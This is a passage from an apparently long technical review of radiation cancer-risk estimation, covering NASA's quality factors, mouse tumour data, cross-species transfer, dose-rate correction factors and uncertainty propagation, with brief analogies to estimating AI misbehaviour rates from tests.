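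The largest differences are for light, slow particles. The 2012 formula gives values as high as 42 for slow protons, but the nearest proton experiments, on mutations in hamster cells, gave values of 3 to 6. Some neutron experiments are compatible with 42, and they are relevant because neutrons act partly by knocking protons loose in tissue. However, international bodies have used similar evidence to justify values two to four times smaller. The new formula lowers NASA's calculated effective doses by up to 19 percent.

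The new curve also fits the experiments better than the 2012 version, with a chi-squared statistic of 28.6 across all the data compared with 55.5 (lower is better). But a simple curve that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) published in 1991 fits almost as well, at 30.9. Many of the same experiments had also guided the choice of the new curve's parameters, so this is a weak test of how well it would fit new data.

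The new ranges are easier to trace back to experiments than the old ones, and Slaba and colleagues describe them as objectively derived. But they still depend on people's decisions to exclude some datasets, give five dissimilar results equal weight, and use the figure of 60. Judgement now enters the calculation at an earlier stage, where a reader is less likely to notice it.

### Disagreement between tumour types

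The largest conflict in the evidence is between liver cancer and leukaemia. In a 2009 experiment, iron ions had an RBE of about 51 for liver cancer in male mice but only 0.48 for acute myeloid leukaemia. The same laboratory repeated the work in another strain. Weil, Ray and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of 28Si Ions, 56Fe Ions, and Protons*, followed the mice until they were dying or reached 800 days of age:

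| Exposure | Mice with liver cancer | Mice with leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 0.4% |
| Gamma rays, 1 Gy | 14.0% | 2.6% |
| Gamma rays, 2 Gy | 17.0% | 6.9% |
| Gamma rays, 3 Gy | 23.0% | 15.3% |
| Iron ions, 0.1 Gy | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Iron ions, 0.2 Gy | 48.4% | 4.4% |
| Iron ions, 1 Gy | 41.7% | 1.6% |

Weil and colleagues found that 0.1 Gy of iron ions more than doubled the rate of liver cancer, while even 2 Gy of gamma rays hardly changed it. Gamma rays had a clear effect on leukaemia, but iron ions did not. They calculated a relative biological effectiveness (RBE) of 67 ± 41 for liver cancer and 0.2 ± 0.4 for leukaemia.

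The difference between the two diseases is clear, but the RBE of 67 for liver cancer is uncertain. Liver cancers stopped increasing above 0.2 Gy of iron, so the researchers took the ion slope from doses up to 0.2 Gy and the gamma-ray slope from doses up to 2 Gy. The gamma-ray slope was 2.4 ± 1.4 percentage points per gray, which is hard to distinguish from zero. A straight line from the unexposed mice to those that received 1 Gy of iron would give an RBE of about 10. The leukaemia RBE also depends on the dose range. It could be as high as 5 at doses up to 0.2 Gy, although Weil and colleagues think there were too few cases to support that.

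One possible explanation is that leukaemia in these mice starts mainly with the loss of part of a single chromosome. Ions cause such losses but also kill many of the affected cells. Liver cancer may depend more on inflammation and other changes in the surrounding tissue.

Because of this evidence, NASA uses a separate quality factor for leukaemia. It exceeds 1 by a quarter as much as the solid-cancer factor does, so it peaks at about 7. Limited human data also support a lower value. In patients given thorotrast, an injected contrast agent that emits alpha particles, the radiation was only about 1.3 times as effective as gamma rays at causing leukaemia. However, the average result for neutrons is above NASA's range for leukaemia, and the result for iron ions is below it.

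All solid cancers share one curve, even though the values in mice were 9 for lung tumours and more than 50 for liver tumours. Some of this variation comes from the analysis rather than biology. Different methods gave an RBEmax of 40 or 140 for life shortening in male mice of one strain exposed to fission neutrons, and 3.5 or 15 in females of the same strain.

Cell experiments mostly give lower values. In most tests, RBEmax peaks at around 5 for mutations and around 10 for cancer-like growth. These results may be too low for whole animals, because cells in a dish lack the surrounding tissue and immune system that influence real tumours. In simulations of chromosome damage by Slaba and colleagues, increasing only the radius of the cell nucleus, from 3 to 6 micrometres, raised peak RBEmax from 27 to 92.

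### Checks against human data

Alpha particles allow a partial check, because some people have inhaled materials that emit them. At 90 keV/µm, a typical LET for an alpha particle, NASA's quality factor averages 23, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 53. For lung cancer, ICRP estimated the effectiveness of alpha particles at 16 to 21 from plutonium, based on workers at the Mayak nuclear plant in Russia, and at 14 from radon.

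All of these estimates fall within NASA's interval and below its average. This suggests the order of magnitude is right, but the interval is so wide that an estimate of 10 or 50 would also have fallen within it. The comparison is also limited because alpha particles from inhaled emitters travel only a short distance and irradiate a small part of the lung, whereas cosmic rays cross the whole body.

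Data from atomic bomb survivors suggest that the quality factor may instead be too low for neutrons. Slaba and colleagues cite two analyses that estimated the neutrons' RBE from these data instead of assuming the usual value of 10. One found 65 (95 percent interval 11 to 170) and the other 80 (20 to 190). NASA's formula gives about 20 at 70 keV/µm, the LET that Slaba and colleagues associate with fission neutrons. The two estimates are very indirect because neutrons made up so little of the survivors' dose, but they are a reason not to treat the alpha-particle results as proof that the quality factor is too high.

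Astronauts' blood provides the most direct check on radiation in space. Feiveson, George and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting chromosome damage in astronauts participating in international space station missions*, studied 38 astronauts over 43 individual missions (five flew twice). About a month before launch, the researchers took blood from each astronaut and exposed it to known doses of gamma rays. After the flight they took more blood and counted damaged chromosomes in about 8,000 cells per sample. This let them estimate how much gamma radiation would have caused the same damage in the same person.

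The average dose in flight was 0.028 Gy and the average RBE was about 3.1, so the missions did as much chromosome damage as roughly 0.087 Gy of gamma rays. Individual RBEs ranged from 2.4 to 4.7. Feiveson and colleagues note that the true variation is probably larger, because they could not estimate how people differed in their response to the space radiation itself.

NASA's models predict an average quality factor of about 2 to 3 on the station, so the match is good. But the average is low because much of the dose there comes from protons and other low-LET particles, so an error in the quality factor near its peak could go unnoticed. The study also measured chromosome damage in lymphocytes, the same effect that NASA used to build the 2025 curve. It supports the calculation as far as chromosome damage but doesn't show whether the same ratio is right for cancer.

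### Whether both radiations cause the same disease

NASA applies the ratio as follows:

cancer risk from an ion dose D = cancer risk from a gamma-ray dose of RBE × D

This equation holds only if the response is close to a straight line at low doses and a ratio measured in mice or cells also applies to people. For cosmic rays, the effects of different particles must also be additive. Slaba and colleagues report that experiments with mixed beams have shown no substantial overall departure from simple addition, though individual results vary.

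The most important assumption is that heavy ions and gamma rays cause the same kind of disease. The equation makes an ion dose equivalent to a larger gamma-ray dose in every respect, including which tumours appear and how often they kill. The AI counterpart proposed earlier, a correction from familiar to unfamiliar kinds of misuse, would need the same assumption about harm. If the unfamiliar kind causes a different sort of harm, no multiple of the familiar harm will describe it.

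Some mouse experiments suggest that the diseases do differ. Weil and colleagues found that liver cancers spread to the lungs significantly more often in mice exposed to silicon or iron ions than in mice exposed to gamma rays or protons. They had not planned to measure this and did not examine the lungs systematically. However, the examiners did not know which radiation each mouse had received, and the result was consistent in two groups of mice irradiated a year apart.

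*Heavy Ion Radiation Exposure Triggered Higher Intestinal Tumor Frequency* reports more intestinal tumours after iron ions than after gamma rays in mice prone to such tumours. An RBE above 1 predicts more tumours, so this result fits the equation. The mice given iron ions also had greater activation of β-catenin, a protein that promotes tumour growth, and this is harder to explain as a larger dose of gamma rays. However, they received at least 1.6 Gy of iron, far more than an astronaut would. *Mutational signatures in tumours induced by high and low energy radiation* reports that patterns of mutation depend on the type of radiation at a more realistic 0.5 Gy, although different mutations don't necessarily make a tumour more dangerous.

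Later work has mostly supported the assumption. In *Genomic mapping in outbred mice reveals overlap in genetic susceptibility*, Edmondson, Gatti and colleagues (2020) used genetically diverse mice, which resemble a human population more closely than a single inbred strain does. They found similar types of tumour in mice exposed to heavy ions, mice exposed to gamma rays and unexposed mice. For some tumour types, but not all, the same regions of the genome also influenced susceptibility. They conclude that this supports using human gamma-ray data to estimate risks from cosmic rays.

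*Tumor aggressiveness is independent of radiation quality* reports a direct test in mice, which found that heavy ions do not produce more aggressive liver and mammary tumours. Michael Weil, whose 2014 study raised the concern about spreading tumours, co-authored both this paper and the one on diverse mice. *Transcriptomic analysis links hepatocellular carcinoma (HCC) in HZE ion irradiated mice* links the liver cancers from heavy ions to a human subtype with relatively good outcomes. On balance, this evidence is against a large difference in aggressiveness, but nearly all of it comes from a few tumour types in mice.

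If heavy-ion tumours were deadlier than ordinary cancers, NASA's estimate of the risk of death would be too low, because NASA calculates it from the number of new cancers using the death rates of ordinary cancers. Cucinotta suggests setting an upper limit by assuming that every radiation-induced cancer is fatal. For the 643-day mission described earlier, NASA's model gives a 7 percent risk of a radiation-induced cancer and a 3 percent risk of dying from one. Greater lethality could therefore raise the average estimate by a factor of 2.3 at most. The real increase would be smaller, since much of the dose comes from protons and other low-LET particles.

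*Flying without a Net* (2022) proposes to avoid the assumption by leaving gamma rays out of the calculation. It takes the excess relative risk directly from mice and rats exposed to neutrons or heavy ions and multiplies it by the cancer rate in the US population:

added human rate = human baseline rate × excess relative risk in rodents

This method does not use the quality factor, the dose-rate correction or the survivor data. For liver cancer in men and breast cancer in women, it predicts about twice the risk that a standard quality-factor model without non-targeted effects does. For lung cancer, its prediction is lower by a factor of between three and more than seven, depending on the version of the standard model. The paper gives smoking as a possible reason, since smoking complicates the lung-cancer data from the survivors but not the data from mice. However, the method relies on the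 untested assumption that heavy ions multiply cancer rates by the same factor in people as in rodents. Because it leaves out the survivors, it has no human radiation data to correct that factor if it is wrong.

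## Combining animal and human evidence on species and dose rate

Animal results are easier to apply to people when researchers can tie them to a risk already measured in people. The relative-potency argument does this with a ratio:

human risk of a new agent = human risk of a known agent × (animal risk of the new agent ÷ animal risk of the known agent)

All the risks are per unit of dose. NASA uses relative biological effectiveness in this way, with heavy ions as the new agent and gamma rays as the known one. A difference in sensitivity between species cancels out if it is the same for both agents.

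### Plutonium and radium

Plutonium emits alpha particles, and some of what enters the body settles in bone. *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Internally Deposited Alpha-Emitting Radionuclides* (Fabrikant, 1987), a summary of a National Research Council report, reports that the human data were then too weak to estimate plutonium's cancer risk directly. Radium also irradiates bone with alpha particles, and researchers know its effects in people from US dial painters, who swallowed it in luminous paint.

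Bijwaard and Dekkers (2007), in *Bone Cancer Risk of 239Pu in Humans Derived from Animal Models*, compared bone cancer deaths in mice, rats and beagles injected with plutonium or radium. They fitted a model in which a cell needs two mutations to become cancerous. Plutonium was about eight times as effective as radium at causing mutations in all three species. They then built a human model for plutonium from data on the radium dial painters and the ratio found in beagles. Its predictions agreed well with published estimates based on other data.

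However, one ratio may not apply at all ages. *Two-mutation models for bone cancer due to radium, strontium and plutonium* reports that plutonium is much less toxic in young beagles than in adults, because growing bone quickly buries it. A ratio from adult dogs could therefore be wrong for children.

### Tests across species

Radium allows a direct test of transfer, since the same substance caused bone cancer in laboratory animals and in people. *Interspecies scaling of risk for radiation-induced bone cancer* reports that a single function describes the results in mice, dogs and humans if time is a fraction of each species' natural lifespan. The dog data give

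t = 790 × d^(−0.29)

where t is the median time to death from bone cancer, in thousandths of a lifespan, and d is the average dose rate to the skeleton, in hundredths of a gray per thousandth of a lifespan. At d = 10, t is about 405, or 41 percent of a lifespan. That is 6 years for a dog that would otherwise live to 15, and 32 years for a person who would otherwise live to 80.

Results for other organs are mixed. Fabrikant gives a lung cancer risk of about 7 percent per gray for plutonium, based on miners who breathed radon, which is only about a third higher than estimates from dogs exposed to plutonium. *Statistical modeling of carcinogenic risks in dogs that inhaled 238PuO2* also found that dog-based risks for lung and bone were consistent with the values used in radiation protection, although the intervals were wide. For liver tumours, the dog-based risk was ten times the value in use,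 but that value is very uncertain.

Even closely related species often differ in which substances give them cancer. *Extrapolation of carcinogenicity between species* (Gold, Manley and Ames, 1992) compared tests of chemicals in rats, mice and hamsters. A chemical that caused cancer in one species did so in a second about 75 percent of the time. About half of the tested chemicals test positive, so chance would produce agreement about 50 percent of the time.

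Animal strains differ in their baseline cancer rates, as countries do, so they also provide evidence on how to transfer risk between human populations. The National Research Council cites a 1988 study by Storer and colleagues, which found that for many tumour types the relative risk from radiation varies less between strains than the absolute risk, and this supports the relative model. A likely reason is that radiation mainly starts cancers by causing mutations, while factors such as hormones and chronic infection make mutated cells multiply. Where those factors are common, more radiation-damaged cells grow into tumours.

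By this reasoning, breast cancer should follow the relative model, since the difference between US and Japanese rates seems to come mostly from hormonal factors. But a pooled analysis found that the excess relative risk per gray was about three times as large in the Japanese survivors as in US women, while the excess absolute risk was similar. The absolute model predicts this pattern. The comparison is imperfect because many of the US women received their dose gradually, from repeated X-rays, but it is direct human evidence against a conclusion drawn largely from animals and cell biology.

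### Estimating how constant the ratio is

The relative-potency argument is exact only if the ratio between two agents is the same in every species. In 1983 William DuMouchel and Jeffrey Harris proposed a way to estimate how far this is from being true. Their model has the following form:

log(risk per unit dose) = overall average + species effect + agent effect + interaction

The species effect covers a general difference in sensitivity, such as mice being more sensitive than people to every agent. The agent effect covers a general difference in potency. The interaction is whatever remains, for instance if plutonium is unusually potent in mice but not in dogs. The hierarchical model treats the interactions as draws from a common distribution and estimates their spread from the data. This separates doubt about the relevance of one experiment to another from the sampling error within each experiment.

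Comparing two agents in two species involves four interactions. If they are independent and each has a standard deviation of σ on the natural-log scale, the difference between the human and animal log ratios has a standard deviation of 2σ. If σ is 0.35, a typical error is a factor of e^0.7, or about two, and the 95 percent range extends to a factor of about four in each direction. Using more mice would reduce the sampling error but not the error from these interactions.

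DuMouchel and Harris applied their method to lung cancer from emissions such as diesel exhaust and roofing tar fumes. For roofing tar, the human data alone gave a standard deviation of 1.41 on the log scale. Adding the other species and agents reduced it to 1.02, and selecting which data to include reduced it further, to 0.74. In a comment on the paper, Kass (1983) considered both lower figures too small.

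Kass objected mainly to the assumption of exchangeability, which treats every combination of species and agent as equally likely to be unusual. People then count as one more species, so agreement among animal tests becomes evidence that people will respond in the same way. Kass suggested mixing the result with that of a model in which the species are unrelated, which would widen the range. DuMouchel and Harris replied that exchangeability was a starting point that biological knowledge could refine.

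The National Research Council used a model of this type for plutonium. According to Fabrikant, the Council combined 15 sets of data on bone cancer in people and animals and estimated the lifetime risk at 0.8 to 11 percent per gray. An earlier calculation by Muggenburg, Mewhinney and colleagues (1983), which compared dogs with the dial painters, gave 12 percent, just above that range. The upper end of the Council's range is about 14 times the lower end, so even a ratio that looks stable in three animal species can leave the human risk very uncertain.

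The same structure could be tried on AI systems, though this is not an established method. Models would take the place of agents, tests the place of animals, and real use the place of humans. Evaluators would multiply an older model's rate of misbehaviour in deployment by the ratio of the new model's test result to the older one's. They could use pairs of models already in deployment to check whether such ratios are stable.

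### The linear no-threshold model

Most radiation protection uses the linear no-threshold model, in which added risk is proportional to dose and no dose is completely safe. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) applies this model to doses below about 100 mGy and to any dose delivered at less than about 5 mGy per hour (Lowe, Roy and colleagues, 2022, *Radiation dose rate effects*). The 643-day mission described earlier delivers its 661 mSv at about 0.04 mSv per hour, so it counts as slow exposure even though the total dose is large.

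Studies of people and animals cannot establish the shape of the dose-response curve below 100 mSv, because radiation adds too few cancers at those doses. The National Research Council therefore based its case for the linear no-threshold model mainly on cell biology. Most cancers grow from a single abnormal cell. At very low doses, doubling the dose doubles the number of cells that an electron track crosses, and each crossing has the same small chance of starting a cancer. A threshold would require cells to repair all this damage perfectly. But even one track can cause complex breaks through both strands of DNA, and cells usually repair these by a process that makes errors.

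For some cancers, risk does not rise in a straight line with dose. Among the atomic-bomb survivors, non-melanoma skin cancers show an excess only above about 500 mSv. Fabrikant reports a practical threshold of about 0.8 Gy for bone cancer from the longer-lived forms of radium. This threshold may arise because bone cancer takes longer to appear at lower dose rates, rather than because the body repairs the damage perfectly. In the formula above, the median delay exceeds a full lifespan when d is below about 0.44, so most of those exposed would die of something else first.

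The National Research Council found that cell experiments gave inconsistent support to the claim that a small dose reduces cancer risk by strengthening the body's defences. In some animal experiments, a small dose modestly changed how fast certain tumours developed but did not lower the lifetime risk of cancer.

### From fast exposure to slow exposure

Even if risk is proportional to dose at low levels, the slope measured in the survivors may be too steep for slow exposure. The usual argument assumes a linear-quadratic curve for doses received all at once:

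risk = αD + βD²

The squared part, as in the earlier gamma-ray example, comes from tracks that act together. If the dose arrives slowly, cells can repair the damage from one track before the next arrives, and only the linear part remains. The dose-rate correction, or DDREF, is the ratio between the two risks:

DDREF = (αD + βD²) ÷ αD = 1 + θD, where θ = β ÷ α

Suppose θ is 0.5 per gray and the dose is 2 Gy. The linear and squared terms of the risk are then equal, so the DDREF is 2. If the same dose is given in ten equal fractions with time for repair between them, the squared term shrinks to a tenth and the total risk falls by 45 percent. At 1 Gy the DDREF is 1.5. A DDREF can therefore be interpreted only if the dose of the fast exposure is known.

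In its 2006 report, BEIR VII, the National Research Council estimated θ from mouse experiments and survivor data together. It began with a probability distribution for θ based on cancer and shortened lives in mice, then gave more weight to the values that best fitted the survivors. To convert θ into a DDREF, it compared the slope of a straight line through the survivor data with the initial slope of a curve through the same data. The results, with 95 percent intervals, were:

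| Evidence | θ per Sv | DDREF for the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse experiments | 0.5 (0.1 to 3.2) | 1.5 (1.0 to 4.4) |
| Survivors, doses up to 1.5 Sv | 0.3 (−0.1 to 1.5) | 1.3 (0.8 to 2.6) |
| Combined | 0.5 (0.1 to 1.2) | 1.5 (1.1 to 2.3) |

Earlier reviews of animal experiments had suggested a DDREF of 2 to 3. The new value is lower mainly because the DDREF rises with dose, and many animals received more than 1 Sv, the single dose that roughly represents the survivors' exposures. With θ at 0.5, the DDREF is 1.5 at 1 Sv, 2 at 2 Sv and 2.5 at 3 Sv.

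The combined range looks more precise than the data justify. In mice, curvature differed significantly by strain, sex and type of cancer, and some of the curves bent the opposite way. The survivor data alone were compatible with a straight line. The committee also had to choose a maximum dose, because the curve flattens at high doses, and it acknowledged that other choices would have given quite different results. By one method, the data from a later analysis of survivors' deaths from solid cancer imply a median DDREF of 3.2 for doses up to 2 Gy, but 1.1 for doses up to about 4 Gy.

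### A distribution based only on human data

Comparing the survivors with people exposed slowly avoids the need to infer the effect of dose rate from a curve. In 2006 such comparisons were too imprecise to be the main basis for risk estimates. The National Research Council noted that a study of nuclear workers in three countries had given a negative estimate of risk per gray, with an interval that extended above the estimate for the survivors.

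By 2018 the human data had improved. Kocher, Apostoaei and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Distribution of Dose and Dose-Rate Effectiveness Factor*, left animals out entirely, partly because laboratory strains are highly inbred and develop different cancers from people. They used estimates of curvature among the survivors together with five comparisons between survivors and people exposed slowly. In this table, a ratio below 1 means that slow exposure was more harmful per gray:

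| People exposed slowly | Outcome | Survivors' ERR ÷ this group's ERR (90 percent interval) |
|---|---|---|
| British workers | New cancers | 1.4 (0.64 to 5.9) |
| British workers | Cancer deaths | 1.0 (0.39 to 5.0) |
| French, British and US workers | Cancer deaths | 0.55 (0.30 to 1.5) |
| Residents near the Techa River, Russia | New cancers | 0.63 (0.33 to 2.2) |
| Residents near the Techa River, Russia | Cancer deaths | 0.64 (0.31 to 2.7) |

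Kocher and colleagues gave the curvature estimates and the comparisons equal weight. Within each group, they gave estimates based on new cancers twice the weight of those based on deaths, and they gave the Techa River results less weight because the doses there are doubtful. They drew values at random in proportion to these weights, so disagreement between studies widened the final range. They also discarded values below 0.2 or above 20 as not credible.

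The resulting DDREF has a median of 1.3 and a 90 percent range from 0.47 to 3.6. About 27 percent of the distribution lies below 1, almost entirely because of the comparisons with people exposed slowly. The weights are judgements, and Lowe and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned the method.

The DDREF is a divisor, so the average risk from slow exposure depends on the average of 1 ÷ DDREF. A median DDREF of 1.3 therefore does not necessarily mean that slow exposure reduces average risk by about a quarter. Suppose the DDREF is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. The risk then either doubles or halves, so on average it rises by 25 percent. Dividing by the average DDREF of 1.25 would instead give a 20 percent reduction. The correct single divisor is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of 1 ÷ DDREF, which is 0.8 here.

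Kocher and colleagues approximate their distribution with a lognormal one that has a median of 1.31 and a geometric standard deviation (GSD, its spread as a multiplying factor) of 1.80. For a lognormal distribution,

harmonic mean = median × exp[−(ln GSD)² ÷ 2] = 1.31 × 0.84 ≈ 1.1

Dividing by 1.1 lowers the average risk by only about 10 percent, because the chance of a DDREF well below 1 offsets most of the expected reduction. If the narrower BEIR VII range is also treated as lognormal, its harmonic mean stays close to 1.5 and the reduction is about a third.

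### Conflict between mice and workers

Using a mouse experiment to set the DDREF is itself a relative-potency argument, with gamma rays delivered slowly as the new agent and gamma rays delivered quickly as the known one. The argument fails if slower exposure reduces risk by a different factor in mice than in people, and the evidence suggests that it might.

Haley, Paunesku and colleagues (2015), in *The Increase in Animal Mortality Risk following Exposure to Sparsely Ionizing Radiation*, pooled lifespan data on 28,289 mice from 16 studies, with total doses up to 1.5 Sv. When they estimated the DDREF only from the curvature of the dose response to fast exposure, they got 0.9 to 3.0. When they included mice that received their dose slowly or in several parts, the estimate was 4.8 to infinity, where infinity means that slow exposure had no detectable effect. Under the linear-quadratic model,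 the two methods should agree. Haley and colleagues concluded that researchers should compare fast and slow exposure directly instead of inferring the effect of slow exposure from the curve for fast exposure.

Direct comparisons in people suggest the opposite. Most of the central ratios in the table above are below 1, and the only one above 1 comes from new cancers in British workers, whose ERR was 0.27 per gray. Using the other British estimate mentioned earlier, 0.52 per sievert, would lower that ratio from 1.4 to about 0.7 if the same survivor figure applied.

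Both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. Haley and colleagues measured deaths from all causes in mice, not human cancer. The worker comparisons cannot separate the effect of dose rate from differences between populations. If the true ERR per gray were twice as high in Western populations, a real dose-rate factor of 1.1 would appear as 0.55. The intervals for the workers are wide enough to include some reduction in risk from slow exposure, but they offer little support for a factor as high as 4.8.

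The choice has a large effect on the estimate. The table below applies different factors to the earlier illustration, in which the survivors' risk is 7.5 percent per sievert and the dose equivalent is 0.6 Sv:

| DDREF | Source or user | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | World Health Organization after the Fukushima accident; German Radiation Protection Commission | 4.5 percent |
| 1.1 | Harmonic mean from Kocher and colleagues | 4.1 percent |
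| 1.5 | National Research Council; NASA | 3.0 percent |
| 2 | ICRP | 2.3 percent |
| 4.8 | Lowest value from Haley and colleagues' slow exposures | 0.9 percent |

An ICRP task group has been reviewing the evidence since 2014. Lowe and colleagues report that the United Nations committee on radiation effects accepts the DDREF as a tool for protection but says no single factor can describe the science.

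In the United States, the DDREF also affects compensation for nuclear workers who develop cancer, because a lower DDREF raises the estimated probability that radiation caused the cancer. The government assesses their claims with a computer program that must account for uncertainty, and Kocher and colleagues designed their distribution for a future version of that program.

The linear no-threshold model has become a political issue. In May 2025 the US president signed an executive order directing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the model. Evidence that slow exposure is less harmful would not by itself justify a threshold, because a larger DDREF only makes the line less steep. A regulator that wanted a threshold would also have to choose a dose for it, and below 100 mSv neither the human nor the animal data are precise enough to identify one.

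## Combining the uncertainties in one risk estimate

Each step in a radiation risk estimate has its own range of plausible values. Analysts use a formula or a simulation to work out how the errors combine. Multiplying the upper ends of all the ranges would exaggerate the uncertainty, because the steps are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

### Multiplying uncertain factors

The formula applies to lognormal quantities, whose logarithms follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. A lognormal distribution suits a factor that cannot be negative and could be, say, half or twice its best estimate. About two thirds of the probability lies between the median divided by the geometric standard deviation (GSD) and the median multiplied by the GSD. The 95th percentile is the median multiplied by GSD^1.645.

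Multiplying factors means adding their logarithms. If the factors are independent, the squared logs of their GSDs also add:

(ln GSD of the product)² = (ln GSD₁)² + (ln GSD₂)² + …

The rule is the same for a divisor such as the dose-rate correction (DDREF), since division only reverses the sign of the logarithm.

As an illustration, suppose the GSDs are 1.3 for the survivors' risk, 1.6 for the population correction, 1.5 for the DDREF and 2.0 for the quality factor. The squared logs are 0.07, 0.22, 0.16 and 0.48, which add up to 0.93. The square root is 0.967, so the combined GSD is e^0.967, or 2.63, and the 95th percentile is 4.9 times the median. The table shows how this result changes under other assumptions:

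| Assumption | Combined GSD | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| All four factors uncertain and independent | 2.63 | 4.9 |
| Quality factor known exactly | 1.96 | 3.0 |
| Survivors' risk known exactly | 2.54 | 4.6 |
| All errors push the result the same way | 6.24 | 20 |

The quality factor accounts for about half of the total and the survivors' risk for only 7 percent, because squaring the uncertainties gives the widest one extra weight. Decades of further follow-up in Hiroshima and Nagasaki would therefore hardly narrow this estimate. The transfer factor proposed earlier for AI is also a product of corrections, so if the step from test to deployment is uncertain by a factor of two, adding test questions to reduce sampling error will help very little.

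The last row shows the effect of full correlation, where the GSDs multiply. Correlation can also narrow the range if errors that raise the result tend to occur with errors that lower it.

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, so its mean is higher than its median. With a GSD of 2.63, the mean is 1.6 times the median. If the median added risk is 3 percent, the mean is 4.8 percent and the 95th percentile is 14.7 percent. A report that gives one "best estimate" should therefore specify whether it is the median or the mean.

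### A calculation by hand

Charles Land, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, used the formula in 1997 to estimate how many thyroid cancers would result from nuclear tests in Nevada. The tests had spread radioactive iodine across the United States, and children received the highest doses, mostly through milk. Land estimated 49,000 extra cases over the lifetimes of people exposed before the age of 20, compared with about 400,000 cases expected without the fallout (Land 1999, *Copy of the Memorandum from Dr. Charles Land to Dr. Richard Klausner*).

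The risk per unit dose had a GSD of 1.95. Land first gave the average dose a GSD of 3, which made the combined GSD 3.6 and the 95 percent limits 4,000 and 608,000. Three months later he amended the memorandum, using a GSD of about 1.4 for the average dose. This matched the institute's range of 1 to 4 rad (0.01 to 0.04 Gy), a factor of two on either side of its estimate. The combined GSD fell to 2.1, and the limits narrowed to 11,300 and 212,000. The upper limit fell by almost two thirds because Land had reinterpreted the uncertainty in the average dose, while the central estimate and the evidence about cancer stayed the same.

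Both intervals assume that radioactive iodine is exactly 0.66 times as effective as X-rays at causing thyroid cancer. Land repeated the central calculation with values from 0.1 to 1, which gave between 7,500 and 75,000 cases. The estimate of 0.66 had 95 percent limits of 0.14 and 3.15, equivalent to a GSD of about 2.2. Including this uncertainty in the formula would widen the final limits from a factor of 4.3 on either side to about 8.5. However, the formula assumes a lognormal distribution, which has no maximum. With these limits, the distribution puts about 30 percent of its probability above 1, and Land knew of no support for values that high.

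### Monte Carlo sampling

Monte Carlo sampling handles such cases by running the calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Using the chain from the first section, with an absorbed dose of 0.2 Gy, two runs might look like this:

| | Survivors' risk per Sv | Population correction | DDREF | Quality factor | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 8.2% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 4.3% |
| Run 2 | 6.9% | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9% |

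After thousands of runs, the average of the last column estimates the mean risk, and the value that 95 percent of the runs fall below estimates the 95th percentile. The inputs can have any distribution, including one with a maximum or one limited to a few values. They can also be correlated, as long as the program draws them together.

Analysts need Monte Carlo sampling when a calculation adds terms as well as multiplying them, because a sum of lognormal quantities is not lognormal. Lifetime risk, for example, is a sum over organs and ages. Analysts also need sampling when the calculation switches between models, as in NASA's program, which randomly selects either the relative or the absolute risk model for each cancer.

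The number of runs limits how precisely the method estimates the tail. For the four-factor example, the standard error of the 95th percentile is about 14 percent with 200 runs, 2 percent with 10,000 and 0.2 percent with a million. Latin hypercube sampling improves precision by dividing each input's distribution into slices of equal probability and drawing once from each, so no part of the range is missed by chance. More runs reduce this numerical error but cannot correct an input distribution that is too narrow or centered on the wrong value.

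A European risk model for astronauts shows one way to handle correlated inputs. *A bespoke health risk assessment methodology for the radiation protection of astronauts* describes how the model's developers refitted published risk models to find how the errors in their parameters are correlated, then drew whole sets of parameters that preserve those correlations. They used 1,000 runs for each point on a graph and 10,000 for each number in a table.

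### Thyroid cancer in the Marshall Islands

The United States carried out 66 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands between 1946 and 1958, and fallout from 20 of them reached inhabited islands. Medical records there are too incomplete for a study like the one in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks from Exposure to Regional Radioactive Fallout* (Land, Bouville and colleagues, 2010) therefore calculates the number of cancers from estimated doses and risk models. It illustrates the method with the example of a girl exposed at age 12.

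The girl lives on one of the mid-latitude atolls in 1954. Her thyroid receives an estimated 0.01 Gy (GSD 1.8) from radiation outside the body and 0.03 Gy (GSD 3.0) from radioactive material she swallowed. Both estimates depend on how much fallout landed on the atoll, so Land and colleagues treat their errors as perfectly correlated. A correlation of 0.8 would make very little difference. Because the two doses add, Land and colleagues use Monte Carlo sampling to find the distribution of the total, which is close to lognormal.

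The risk per gray comes from the thyroid model in the National Research Council's BEIR VII report. For females exposed before the age of 30, the excess relative risk (ERR) per gray is

1.05 × e^(−0.083 × (age at exposure − 30))

which is 4.68 at age 12. Multiplying the dose by this value gives the ERR from the girl's exposure. Land and colleagues then divide by a DDREF that can take only a few values between 0.5 and 4, so this step also required sampling. No population correction is necessary, since they use the purely relative model for thyroid cancer. The last step multiplies the ERR by the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer without fallout:

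| Step | Median | GSD | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid dose | 0.026 Gy | 2.51 | 0.039 Gy |
| ERR per gray | 4.68 | 1.96 | 5.86 |
| ERR from this dose | 0.12 | 3.13 | 0.23 |
| ERR after the dose-rate correction | 0.081 | 3.40 | 0.17 |
| Added lifetime risk | 0.094% | 3.40 | 0.20% |

The mean added risk is 1 in 500, and the median is about half of that. With a GSD of 3.40, the 90 percent range runs from about 0.013 to 0.70 percent, and its upper end is 56 times its lower end. Based on the squared logs of the GSDs, about 57 percent of the uncertainty comes from the dose, 30 percent from the risk per gray and 13 percent from the DDREF. The physical dose is the least certain factor for these islanders, although it is one of the best known for astronauts.

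The GSD does not change in the last step because the example treats the baseline risk as exact. But the islands had no complete cancer statistics, so Land and colleagues adjusted US rates using data on native Hawaiians. Their adjusted lifetime risk of thyroid cancer for women is 1.73 percent, while the example uses 1.17 percent, close to the unadjusted US figure. With 1.73 percent, the girl's mean added risk would be 0.29 percent instead of 0.20 percent.

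For all 24,783 people exposed between 1948 and 1970, Land and colleagues estimate that fallout adds 50 thyroid cancers (90 percent range 12 to 120) to a baseline of 190. For all cancers together, it adds 170 (44 to 380) to a baseline of 10,600. The 82 people who were on the atolls of Rongelap and Ailinginae during the largest test account for 12 of the 50 extra thyroid cancers. Without fallout, fewer than one thyroid cancer would be expected in that group.

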